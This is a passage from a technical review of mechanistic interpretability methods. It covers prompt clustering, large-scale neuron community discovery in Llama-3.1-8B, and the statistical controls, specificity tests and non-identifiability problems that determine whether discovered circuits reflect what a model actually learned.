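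Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit for one group of prompts works on another. Two signals can differ without much effect on the output. ACC++ also gives an incomplete account of the mechanism, because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

### Several mechanisms in one prompt

Sorting examples into groups assumes that each example belongs in one of them. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this assumption fails for entity binding. Suppose a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and has to say who loves pie. It could note that pie was in the second clause and retrieve the person from that clause (the positional mechanism). It could look for the name that belongs with "pie" (the lexical mechanism). Or it could follow a pointer to "Ann" that it has already retrieved (the reflexive mechanism). The pointer can be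 useful because a language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of "Ann" can't include a word that comes later.

To separate the three, they designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| | What each person loves | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann: ale, Joe: jam, Pete: pie, Tim: tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
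| Second prompt | Joe: ale, Ann: pie, Pete: jam, Tim: tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the original prompt. The model should then answer "jam" if the copied information means "second position", "ale" if it means "whatever belongs to Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to "pie".

In lists of 20, Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on position for items at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a consistent pattern across nine models, and a causal model combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. Sorting the prompts could not separate these mechanisms, because the model uses more than one of them on the same prompt.

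This may explain why Rai and colleagues had trouble with the middle positions. In Qwen, the circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 60–76%, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41% between the first and eighth. Their algorithm gave the first and last positions their own groups but scattered the six in between. If the mixture changes gradually along the list, there may be no correct number of groups, but k-means will always draw boundaries.

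The two studies agree less about the ends of the list. In Llama, the circuits for the first and eighth boxes fail to transfer in either direction, although we might expect one circuit to serve both if the first and last items both depend mainly on position. The different list lengths could partly explain this. The model might also use the same strategy in both cases but carry it out with partly different components. Whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on whether we count strategies or sets of components.

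### Groups that came from the model in the first place

Grouping examples by the model's own computation can stop a search from averaging over examples that only a person would group together. It may also keep a mechanism used by a small minority of examples from being lost in the average. But it doesn't guarantee one mechanism per group. Clusters 382 and 475 were formed this way, and the circuit for each still contained more than one route to the answer. The averaged circuit can't show whether different sentences use different routes or whether the model combines the routes in every sentence.

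Researchers could test whether a cluster has one mechanism by dividing it, building a circuit for each part, and testing each circuit on the other part. They would then compare the results with those from random divisions. The method Rai and colleagues used would need a contrast prompt for every example, and these clusters don't have those prompts. ACC++ doesn't need them, so it could at least help researchers decide where to divide a cluster, but they would still have to test the resulting circuits.

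The clusters may also be too small for a convincing test. Michaud and colleagues' clusters contained 25 tokens on average, whereas Rai and colleagues tested each variant on 200 prompts and had a median noise floor of 5.6 points. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the floor for 25 would be about 16 points. In six of the seven pairs that failed both ways, at least one of the two shortfalls was smaller than that. A convincing test would therefore need many more examples of each behaviour, but Rai and colleagues list assigning new examples to existing groups as an open problem.

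## Finding groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of small clusters by grouping a model's neurons instead of its predictions. The researchers look for neurons that matter on the same prompts, then investigate what those neurons do. They can test a group on any new text, not just the examples that produced it. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire and Imperial College London, searched Llama-3.1-8B with ten million prompts and tested the resulting groups on about nine million others. This appears to be the largest causal test so far of model parts that researchers found without naming a behaviour first.

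### Why search among neurons

Circuits made of neurons can be sparse, although Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE features to account for subject-verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced much of this gap to where in the MLP block researchers had measured. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of that vector. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, circuits for agreement in Llama-3.1-8B became about 100 times smaller.

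Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with RelP, an attribution method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on the current input, and then takes the gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also remained competitive when scored without contrast prompts, although the circuit evaluation still compared the singular and plural verbs.

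*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller group in the same model. The group's 28 neurons, all in layer 18, add numbers, including in questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the layer's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

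Agreement and addition are the kind of tasks that raise the selection concern, so these results don't show that most behaviours depend on a few neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that neurons don't always correspond to single interpretable computations. Shilov and colleagues investigated how many other behaviours are "neuron-sparse", meaning a small group of neurons carries them out.

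### From prompts to groups

A prompt in this study is a passage of text that stops at some token, and the method considers only the neurons' activity at that last token. Each neuron gets the score

$$\text{score} = \left|\,a \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\log P(\hat{y}\mid x)\,\right|$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt $x$ and $\hat{y}$ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next. This is the usual straight-line estimate of what happens when the neuron is set to zero, without its sign. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6.

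The score requires neither a contrast prompt nor a correct answer, because $\hat{y}$ is the model's own prediction. Shilov and colleagues also don't require the model to be confident, whereas the earlier clustering methods kept only tokens that the model predicted well.

To check the score, they looked for the 28 addition neurons. The 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest average scores on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, which use 15 of the 28, the top 40 included 14 of those 15. A random choice of 40 from the layer's 14,336 neurons would usually include none, so chance clearly doesn't explain the overlap. But this again tests the score on a mechanism that people had already found, and three researchers worked on both papers.

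For each prompt, the method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 out of about 430,000. It then counts how often each pair of neurons appears together. Neurons that are important on many prompts often appear together by chance, so the method converts each pair's count to a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the number expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies.

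Suppose one neuron is on the list for 100,000 of ten million prompts and another is on it for 50,000. If the two were independent, they would appear together about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 22. If they appear together 700 times, the z-score is about 9. Shilov and colleagues link two neurons if their z-score is at least 8 and they appear together at least five times, so as few as five prompts can link two rare neurons.

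An algorithm called Leiden then divides this network into groups, which the paper calls communities. It searches for the division that maximises

$$\sum_{C}\left(w_C - \gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $w_C$ is the total strength of the links inside community $C$, $n_C$ is the number of neurons in it, and $\gamma$ sets the resolution. Every pair of neurons inside a community costs $\gamma$, so a community has to be tightly linked to be worth forming. Take three neurons whose links have strengths of 300, 200 and 100. With $\gamma = 128$, grouping all three gives 600 − 384 = 216, while grouping only the strongest pair gives 300 − 128 = 172, so the algorithm groups all three. With $\gamma = 256$, the three together give −168 and the strongest pair gives 44, so it groups only the pair.

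Shilov and colleagues use six resolutions, from 32 to 1,024, because no single resolution suits every mechanism. They pool the results and keep communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

### Three tests

To test a community on a new prompt, the researchers choose a set of layers $S$ that contain some of its neurons. They zero certain neurons in those layers at the last token, then measure the KL divergence between the model's normal prediction and the altered one.

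| Test | Neurons set to zero in the layers $S$ | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community's neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model originally gave one next token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.7 means that this probability has fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

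The layer necessity test prevents a community from passing the sufficiency test trivially. If the MLP neurons in those layers contributed nothing on a prompt, researchers could keep any six of them and the model would still make the same prediction.

The community has to pass all three tests in the same set of layers, but Shilov and colleagues try every unbroken stretch of its list of layers. That gives 21 sets for a community with neurons in six layers and 120 for one with neurons in 15. The prompt counts as "explained" if the community passes in any one of these sets. With so many attempts for each of thousands of communities, some will pass by chance.

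This sufficiency test is also much weaker than the usual faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. It leaves intact the attention heads, the MLP blocks in other layers and all computation at earlier tokens. Passing it shows that the model can make the prediction without the other MLP neurons in the chosen layers at one position, but not that the community can produce the prediction alone.

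Removing all the other neurons together may hide some that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of two parts that push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. Their method therefore requires that the parts it labels unimportant can be removed in any combination, including those an optimiser picks to do the most damage. It meets this standard only partly, since the divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should be completely robust to such attacks, but Shilov and colleagues' communities were tested with only one combination, in which all the other neurons were removed.

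### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The paper's main example is a community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This does not show whether removing the community would harm other predictions.

Shilov and colleagues also asked the opposite question, how often the community matters when a text does end in "an". They sampled 8,000 such prompts without checking whether the community passed on them, and intervened on six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. Before any intervention, the model's top prediction had an average probability of 0.57.

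| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the probability of the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

These layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, and ten of them are enough to preserve the prediction on most of the prompts. Removing the six neurons usually matters, but it makes little difference for some prompts, including stock phrases such as "to give you an example". Removing six random neurons made little difference, but that is a weak comparison because most neurons hardly matter on any given prompt.

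Removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing them along with nearly all the others. Shi and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, where knocking out a circuit could do more damage than knocking out the entire model. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote words that would be wrong after "an", and the six normally outweigh them. If so, the other neurons in these layers are part of the mechanism too, and the sufficiency test misses them because it removes them all at once.

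The example also shows that these explanations are partial. Llama continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", at a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial". The community explains why the next word starts with a vowel, but some other part of the model must produce the preference for a word meaning "very important".

The six neurons also differ in importance. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passed and tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing its members. They turned off the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present and 4.56 with none. The neuron in layer 14 reduced it to 0.68 by itself, and adding the neuron in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07.

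Yet the model still works without the neuron in layer 14. Removing any one of the six neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing both the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons raised it to 0.65, and also removing the layer-12 neuron raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which several neurons promote the same result and most of them are replaceable.

A community that copies names from earlier in the text is an exception. Removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

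A community can therefore pass all three tests while containing neurons the behaviour doesn't need, because the tests don't check that every member contributes. On these 100 prompts, two of the six neurons would have been enough. A community's size is better understood as an upper limit on how many neurons the behaviour needs in those layers.

### One prompt in ten

Coverage is the share of ordinary inputs for which some circuit passes the causal tests. Unlike a success rate among published circuits, it also counts the inputs for which researchers found nothing. On about 8.9 million held-out prompts, Shilov and colleagues report the following:

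| Minimum number of layers that one community must explain | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 8.7% |
| 12 | 3.3% |

The layers have to belong to a single set in which one community passes all three tests, but they don't have to be adjacent. Most of the explained prompts therefore involve at least four layers. Small communities account for much of the coverage. When communities are limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, coverage for one layer is still 6.7%.

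"Explained" applies only to what the MLP neurons in those layers contribute at the last token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so even the 3.3% figure may leave out the MLP neurons in 20 of them, as well as every attention head. The results don't show that we understand how the model makes one in ten of its predictions. Shilov and colleagues call "explained" shorthand for a partial explanation.

They compare the 10.3% with a random baseline of 3%, which comes from a separate, smaller experiment. They took the communities that had explained at least one prompt and randomly swapped neurons among them within each layer. This preserved the number of neurons each community had in each layer and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. On the same 852,263 prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.91% and the real ones 9.94%.

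This baseline is stricter than one made of random neurons, because every neuron in it came from a successful community. It tests whether the grouping matters, and it evidently does. But shuffling cannot affect some of the successes. Suppose a community has only one neuron in layer 20 and passes when $S$ is layer 20 alone. If that neuron becomes the only layer-20 member of another community after shuffling, the test on that layer will be identical and will pass again, even though the neuron is now grouped with the wrong neurons from other layers.

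Such cases could account for part of the 2.91%. They would disappear if the baseline had to pass in four layers at once, so the real communities would probably have a larger relative advantage under that criterion. Shilov and colleagues give the baseline only for the one-layer criterion, which makes the 8.7% and 3.3% figures harder to judge.

The figures seem to hold for new text. Coverage was 10.2% on the prompts used to build the communities, almost the same as on the held-out prompts. When the researchers selected the best six resolutions using only the original prompts, they got the same six. This rules out simple overfitting to those prompts, but it doesn't show whether a graph built from a different sample would contain the same communities.

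Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure coverage by how much of a model's overall performance their pieces preserve. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of only 205 per token. When the model runs on just the pieces to which the method assigns any importance for each token, its average loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss the original model had after about 12% of its training.

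This method explains every prediction, but its explanations are somewhat wrong on average. The neuron communities cover only about 10% of prompts, and their explanations of those are partial but fairly accurate. The two results are hard to compare directly, partly because Llama-3.1-8B is more than 100 times larger than the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied.

### What the communities do

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort 5,281 communities into eight classes. These were the communities found at a resolution of 256 that had explained at least ten held-out prompts. For each community, they gave the classifier up to 100 of those prompts, along with the model's predictions before and after removing the community. They acknowledge that some of the labels may be wrong or too broad.

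| Class | Share of the explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Few communities deal with grammar, but those that do apply to many prompts. Most communities are much narrower. One promotes "each" in "come together to help each other", but not in other uses of the word. Some do things that a researcher would be unlikely to think of writing a dataset for, which is a good argument for searching automatically. For example, two neurons in layer 29 suppress "fraction" and related words. After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 21%, which rises to 74% without the two neurons.

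The retrieval and computation category includes arithmetic, copying from the text and recalling facts. Without one community of 42 neurons, the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. Another community, of eight neurons, handles addition in ordinary sentences. When a prompt describes 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicts "three" for the remainder, but without this community it predicts "four".

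These are probably the most interesting behaviours in the collection, but they are rare. Communities at this resolution cover 5.7% of held-out prompts, and these behaviours account for 2.9% of that, or about one held-out prompt in 600. The method has found many small mechanisms for choosing the form of the next word, but few for working out an answer.

It is also unclear how well most of these descriptions would hold on new examples. The recall check for "an" was possible because texts that end in "an" are easy to collect. According to Shilov and colleagues, the behaviour of many other communities has no clear boundary, which makes it hard to collect an independent sample of prompts where it should appear. The classifier is given only prompts on which the community has already passed, which can make a narrow pattern look like a general function.

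### What an automatic method selects

The method favours certain behaviours, most obviously those that few neurons carry out, even though nobody chose "an" or "fraction" in advance. The search keeps five neurons per layer and discards communities of more than 128, so it would miss a behaviour that depends on 5,000 neurons, each with a small effect. It also leaves out the last two layers, because their attributions looked less sparse and made the search noisier.

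Shilov and colleagues point out that their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily. It links neurons only if they appear together several times. They speculate that training may reserve small groups of neurons for computations that a model performs often and has to get exactly right, such as closing a bracket. Because the method favours frequent behaviours, the results don't show whether rare ones are less sparse.

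The method looks only at the last token, so it misses another large class of mechanisms. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they occur, while others add them at the equals sign. The method could find only the neurons at the equals sign. The copying community may likewise work with attention heads, but Shilov and colleagues did not test this.

The three tests are biased towards large effects. A community that shifts many predictions slightly, with a divergence of 0.3 each time, fails all three.

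This resembles the streetlight problem, with an algorithm choosing where to search. Unlike in the usual case, we know what the algorithm searched and how often it failed, since about 90% of prompts are recorded as unexplained.

People influenced the search by choosing the prompts. Shilov and colleagues added about 500,000 prompts, nearly 5% of the total, to target behaviours already known to be neuron-sparse. About half of these were computer code. The others included grammatical words in French, German, Spanish and Russian, places where a text switches language, quiz answers and passages that the model had memorised. They also chose the main data deliberately, taking a quarter of it from mathematical text.

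"Discovery" is too strong a word for behaviours in the added prompts. The algorithm selected the neurons, but a person had chosen prompts where small groups were likely to exist. Because five shared appearances can be enough to link two neurons, even a small collection of such prompts could produce many communities. Rebuilding the graph without these prompts would show how many. This objection applies less to the example of "an", since English articles were not among the targets.

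The added prompts probably have little effect on the coverage figure. The researchers also prepared 416,000 targeted prompts for the held-out evaluation. If all these were among the 8.9 million, and communities explained them twice as often as the rest, coverage of the remaining prompts would still be about 9.8%. The smaller experiment evaluated only ordinary web, encyclopedia and mathematical text, and found 9.94% coverage.

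Small groups of neurons could explain more than 10.3% of the model's behaviour, because the method can miss mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues note that this can happen when the data contain too few relevant prompts, when the score fails to pick out the right neurons, or when Leiden separates them. At any one resolution, Leiden puts each neuron in a single community, so it may split up a group that shares a neuron with another.

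More of the same text or more resolutions would probably not raise coverage much. The experiment with one million prompts reached almost the same coverage as the one with ten million, although the two also differed in other ways. Using 14 resolutions instead of six raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%.

The choice of score makes a much larger difference. In the smaller experiment, ranking neurons by activation times gradient gave a coverage of 9.94%, compared with 6.31% for gradient alone and 2.72% for activation alone. Activation alone did slightly worse than the shuffled communities. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores but did not include RelP, the method that worked best for neurons in Arora and colleagues' experiments on agreement.

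## Whether the circuits would pass the tests anyway

Passing a causal test is good evidence for a circuit only if a wrong circuit would probably have failed. Nobody can check thousands of automatically produced circuits by hand, so researchers need controls that show how often wrong circuits pass.

### Luck

If circuits that explain nothing pass a test 5% of the time, about 250 out of 5,000 such circuits will pass. A paper that presents the best 20 will look convincing.

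*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous case of this. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

To make such a correction, researchers need a p-value for each circuit, which is the probability that a worthless circuit would score at least as well. They can estimate it by running the same method on $B$ controls, such as random groups of examples or networks with scrambled weights:

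$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the circuit's score and $T_b$ is the score on control $b$. A circuit that beats all 100 controls gets a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The strictest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 5,000 circuits the threshold becomes 0.00001, which would require 99,999 controls per circuit. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more practical because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the accepted circuits. It sorts the p-values and accepts the $k$ smallest, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/5000$. With 100 controls per circuit, it would start accepting circuits once about 1,000 of the 5,000 had beaten all their controls. So 100 controls are enough if valid circuits are common, but if only 50 were valid, researchers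 would need many more controls to find them.

The shuffled communities that Shilov and colleagues used as a baseline indicate roughly how much coverage to expect by chance, but not which of the real communities passed by chance.

### Using the same data twice

Correcting for many tests doesn't help if every test is biased in the same direction. This bias arises when researchers select something because it looks strong in some data, then measure its strength in the same data. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it as one reason brain-imaging studies reported implausibly large correlations.

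For example, suppose 10,000 features have no real effect on a small cluster, and noise gives their estimated average effects a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten highest estimates will average about 0.34, but on new examples the same ten features will average about zero. Held-out inputs solve this problem completely if researchers choose the features on one set of examples and test them on another.

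Clustering creates a harder version of this problem. Suppose 100 measurements from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 are split at the median. The averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6, and an ordinary t-test will give a t of about 13, which would normally be overwhelming evidence for two populations. New measurements don't help, because splitting them at the same point produces about the same difference. A valid test has to use something other than the quantity that defined the groups.

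Automatically found behaviours can have this problem because the clusters may come from gradients with respect to weights, while the circuits come from attribution scores, which also use gradients. For an MLP neuron the connection is exact. Suppose the neuron has activation $a$ and adds $a\,w_i$ to the $i$-th entry of the residual stream, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that entry. The gradient for the weight $w_i$ is then $a\,g_i$, so

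$$a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = a\sum_i w_i\,g_i = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

The left side is the neuron's attribution score for zero ablation, apart from the sign. The right side contains only the weights, which are the same for every example, and the weight gradients, which define the cluster. So if two tokens have identical weight gradients, every MLP neuron must have the same attribution score on both. The samples in a real cluster are less similar than that, and SAE features are not neurons, but the features' scores still depend on the same gradients of the loss. Some agreement between a gradient cluster and its circuit is therefore built in, and consistent attribution scores should not count as confirmation of the cluster.

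Testing on held-out inputs only partly solves this problem, because somebody has to decide which new examples belong to the cluster, and choosing them by their gradients reintroduces it. True interventions, such as ablation, are a stronger test. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and ablation is a large one, so the prediction can be wrong. But where the gradient is accurate, the ablation result was also partly predictable.

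Researchers therefore also need a matched random group. For cluster 475, this could be the same number of other contexts in which Pythia-70M confidently predicts "to", chosen without looking at gradients. Researchers would build a circuit for this group with the same search and test it with the same ablations. If it did as well as the cluster's circuit, the gradients would have added only a list of places where the next word is "to". Rai and colleagues made a similar comparison with random partitions of their prompts.

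Neuron communities largely avoid the problem, because Shilov and colleagues test them on new prompts that nobody has to assign to a community first. A community has an advantage because it can pass in any set of layers, but the baseline accounts for this as long as the shuffled communities can also pass in any set of layers.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can easily beat chance and still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. The researchers gave BERT random weights 100 times and trained new probes each time. The probes on the trained model were not significantly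 better than the probes on the random-weight versions at any layer.

Random layers preserve some information about which words were in a film review, and a probe can use it even though the layers haven't learned anything about film reviews. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model did do better than the random versions, which is more encouraging.

Circuits and features may have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and others in which exhaustive searches found circuit explanations of small random networks. Unlike a dead salmon, a random network does compute something, and a circuit could describe that computation correctly. But researchers usually make further claims, for example that a feature represents succession because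 the model learned to count. If features with equally convincing labels turn up in random networks, the label is poor evidence that the model learned anything.

A fully random network is a poor control for the clustering pipeline, however. Marks and colleagues kept only tokens that the model gave a high probability. An untrained network would give almost no tokens a high probability, so the pipeline would stop before it found a cluster. Controls that preserve more of the model would work better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block, rotating the activations at one layer or using a partly trained version of the model, and says that some of these take no more compute than one run of the model.

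### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can outperform random parts of a trained model and still reveal little about the behaviour it is meant to explain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how often this happens for six chosen tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours and two sets of science questions.

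For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then measured two things. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the others:

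$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, measured on 200 held-out prompts. They did this for components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. They also used two attribution methods: EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients method of Hanna and colleagues, and RelP.

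| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Removing the component circuit that EAP-IG finds for addition or science questions harms that task barely more than removing the circuit for a different task. Yet these circuits would have passed most of the usual checks. The researchers used held-out prompts and real ablations, and compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. On average, the model lost 56% more of its original accuracy when they removed the EAP-IG circuit than when they removed the random set.

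The random set didn't reveal the problem because it came from outside the circuit. Some MLP blocks are important for almost everything the model does, and these were already in the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker that begins every text, which can't have much to do with any particular task. Researchers need to compare a circuit with the circuits of other behaviours to find such parts.

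Neuron circuits pass the comparison with other tasks, except for indirect objects, where removing the circuit had no effect on accuracy. This makes some sense, since Wang and colleagues explained that task almost entirely with attention heads, and these circuits contain none. Any method that searches only among neurons could fail in the same way.

The very low reuse of neurons is less serious than it looks, partly because each prompt's list is so long. Ten per cent of the neurons in these models is at least 22,000, so the 3.9% that recurs is still about 900 neurons. If those neurons matter, they could be most of the mechanism, and the rest of each list could be noise or detail about that prompt. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in a larger model. List length is not the whole explanation, though, because reuse stayed much lower among neurons than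 among components at every size the researchers tried.

The two attribution methods also often select different components. Their circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index (the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one) of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affects the circuit more than the choice of task does. EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks, over 90% in the two Gemma models, which probably explains much of the overlap between tasks. At the neuron level, the choice of task matters more. The two methods' circuits for the same task have an index of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks barely overlap unless both tasks consist of science questions.

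The researchers tested SAE features only in Gemma-2-2B, where feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This is mildly encouraging for the circuits of Marks and colleagues, which also consist of features. But the six tasks tested are very different from one another, so a cluster of sentences that continue with "to" needs a harder comparison, such as a cluster that continues with "of". Removing the circuit for "to" should harm the model's predictions on the first cluster much more than on the second.

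### Circuits that the search creates

Some search methods adjust a circuit until it performs the task well with the rest of the model removed. The resulting circuit may work in isolation but not be what performs the task in the complete model.

A replication of the work on weight-sparse transformers found clear signs that a circuit can pass the tests even when the model never learned the behaviour. In one task, a small model reads a phrase such as "when Rita left," and should continue with "she". Pruning produced small circuits that looked interpretable, as in the original work. The replication then applied the same algorithm to a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had never learned this task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about ten nodes,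 and that difference is too small to make a small circuit convincing evidence of what the model learned.

The circuits for real tasks had faults too. In the complete model, one attention head attends mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to all the words and succeeds only because the values it reads are close to zero everywhere except at the name. Some other nodes also had different meanings in the model and the circuit.

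Ordinary held-out prompts would miss a further failure. The replication pruned the model on a task in which two people appear and the right pronoun refers to the first, using only prompts where the two had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these prompts by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Many pruning runs found a circuit that gave the wrong answer when both people had the same gender, although the complete model still favoured the right pronoun. Researchers can detect this failure only with prompts on which the possible rules give different answers, and for an automatically found behaviour they may not know what the possible rules are.

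This was a single replication on very small models, and it tested only one pruning method. Searches that rank parts by attribution score are probably less prone to the problem, since they don't adjust the circuit to improve its result. But the nonsense task is an easy control to run with any method. Researchers could use an arbitrary rule to assign wrong next tokens to a cluster's contexts, then check whether their method still produces a small and accurate circuit.

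### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when several answers fit the evidence equally well, no matter how much of that evidence they collect.

The smallest networks give the clearest examples, because researchers can try every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit.

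Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by a connection that does nothing, so the network need not contain 85 separate mechanisms. The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to work alone to pass. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and larger networks had more explanations. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number. Language models also use their weights for many tasks, which gives some reason to hope that they are less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should demonstrate it.

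Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. Their search favours circuits that perform the task, have few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to perform it. After finding one circuit for indirect objects, they searched again with an added penalty for each edge in that circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for the docstring task and several grammatical tasks, and conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations.

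The two circuits share few edges, but those edges seem to matter a great deal. Removing the first circuit leaves over 90% of the second in place, so the model should still manage the task if the second circuit works independently. Instead, the model's accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 shared edges, or the other 30,000 edges overwhelm it in the complete model. Both possibilities count against Chen and colleagues' claim that such circuits are already active side by side when the model runs normally.

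Chen and colleagues' other results suggest that the edges shared by all the circuits account for most of the accuracy. In 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy. From them, Chen and colleagues extracted a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy, which runs from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head in layer 10, and then to the output.

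The three-edge circuit may well be another product of the search. It has no edge that could direct the head's attention to particular words, so the head has to average over all of them. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of names they attend to. If such a head averaged over the whole sentence, it would lower John's score more than Mary's simply because John appears twice. That shortcut would give the right answer, but Wang and colleagues found that the model normally chooses Mary in a different way.

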